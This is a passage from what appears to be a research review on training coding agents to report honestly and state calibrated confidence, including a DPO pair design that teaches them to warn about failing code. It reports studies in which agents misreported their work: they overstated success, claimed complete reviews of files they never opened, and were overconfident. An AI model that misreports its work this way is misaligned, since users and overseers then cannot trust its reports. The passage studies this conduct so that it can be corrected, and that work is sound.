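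Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real work against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change ensured that database tables existed, but the new routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

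The 37.2% includes small errors in otherwise successful work, so it isn't the share of failed programs that agents call successful. It also includes claims that an agent had no good way to know were false, whereas the summary test shows the model the failures.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted only claims that conflict with the agent's own record. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, each small enough to read in full. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

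Agents can also misjudge their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests one possible cause of overconfidence. Its agent worked on business tasks and almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. Unlike code that crashes, code that breaks a company policy may run without producing an error message. Training that rewards a model when its code runs could therefore teach it to treat running as success. The paper didn't test this explanation by changing the training.

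### Little training aimed at the problem

Very little published work trains a model to state calibrated confidence in its own code, whether with preference pairs or scoring-rule rewards. Damani and colleagues' rewards could apply directly to code, with a test result as the outcome, but their experiments used general questions and maths. *When to Answer and When to Defer* proposes training code models to be more cautious when uncertain, but leaves the experiments to future work. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend training on passing and failing programs for the same task, so that a model can't predict failure just from the task's difficulty.

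The closest precedent is *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which applies DPO to tool use. In each pair, the chosen answer uses the required tool correctly if it is available, or states that it is missing. Judging whether a tool is available is easier than predicting whether a program will fail, because the prompt shows which tools the model has.

### Four answers to one problem

Preference pairs for code could teach both correctness and honesty. For example, the earlier task was to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. One program does this, and another fails because it adds every number in an even position. Either program can appear with or without a warning that it may be wrong, which gives four possible answers. The warning is accurate after the failing program and a false alarm after the passing one.

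An answer's log-ratio is again the sum of its parts. Write $P$ and $F$ for the log-ratios of the passing and failing programs, $w_P$ and $w_F$ for a warning after each, and $s_P$ and $s_F$ for stopping without one. The four answers form six pairs:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, no warning | Failing, no warning | $\beta(P - F + s_P - s_F)$ | Correctness |
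| Passing, warning | Failing, warning | $\beta(P - F + w_P - w_F)$ | Correctness |
| Failing, warning | Failing, no warning | $\beta(w_F - s_F)$ | Warning about a program that fails |
| Passing, no warning | Passing, warning | $\beta(s_P - w_P)$ | Not warning about a program that works |
| Passing, no warning | Failing, warning | $\beta(P - F + s_P - w_F)$ | Correctness, mixed with fewer warnings |
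| Passing, warning | Failing, no warning | $\beta(P - F + w_P - s_F)$ | Correctness, mixed with more warnings |

When both answers contain the same program, the program's log-ratio cancels and DPO compares only having the warning with not having it. Training needs such pairs for both failing and passing programs, because otherwise the model could satisfy every pair by always warning or never warning.

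Most code methods use the pass–fail pairs in the first row. Training on these pairs makes the failing program less likely, but they contain no warning, so the model gets no example of what to add when it writes a failing program anyway. The term $s_P - s_F$ slightly discourages ending the answer after the failing program. But this affects only the token that ends the answer, and the lost probability could go to a comment or more code as easily as to a warning.

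Pass–fail pairs are also missing for the problems a model never solves, where warnings matter most. Rathnasuriya and Yang drew 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ problems, and CodeLlama failed all 50 attempts on about 90 of them. Each of these problems could still supply pairs that teach the model to warn, because such a pair needs only one failing program.

Preference pairs are better suited to teaching a model to warn that its code may fail than to teaching it to state a percentage, because a warning is a yes-or-no decision. As with refusals, the balance of the pairs affects how often the model warns. If 30% of a group of its programs fail and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, fully fitting one honesty pair per program at a beta of 0.1 makes it almost never warn about programs in that group. That is the right policy if a missed failure is as bad as a false alarm.

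If a missed failure is four times as bad as an unnecessary warning, the developer can give the pairs from failing programs four times the weight. When the chance of failure is 30%, training then multiplies the odds of a warning by $(4 \times 0.3/0.7)^{10}$, or about 220, so a model that warned half the time before training would warn more than 99% of the time after it. In general, a weight of $k$ makes warnings more likely wherever the chance of failure is above $1/(1+k)$, which is 20% for a weight of four.

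The honesty pairs should be built from the model's current programs, after any training for correctness. If that training raises the pass rate on one kind of problem from 40% to 70%, pairs built beforehand will mostly favour a warning, even though most of the new programs work. Test quality matters as much here as it does in training for correctness, because a broken program that passes the tests would teach the model not to warn about it.

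This full design seems to be untested on code. Nikazad and Ramanujan's pairs of right and wrong verdicts on maths answers resembled its honesty pairs, but the trained model still missed more than half of its errors. Weighting could correct this if the cause was an excess of "pass" verdicts in the data, but it can't help a model tell two programs apart. The AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 suggest that this may be the harder part.

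Reporting confidence is easier for an agent that has already run the tests, because it can read the result. A preference pair can then use the same code and test log with two different reports, such as "3 of 20 tests still fail" and "all tests pass". A program can check each report against the log, so the label doesn't depend on estimating what the model knows.
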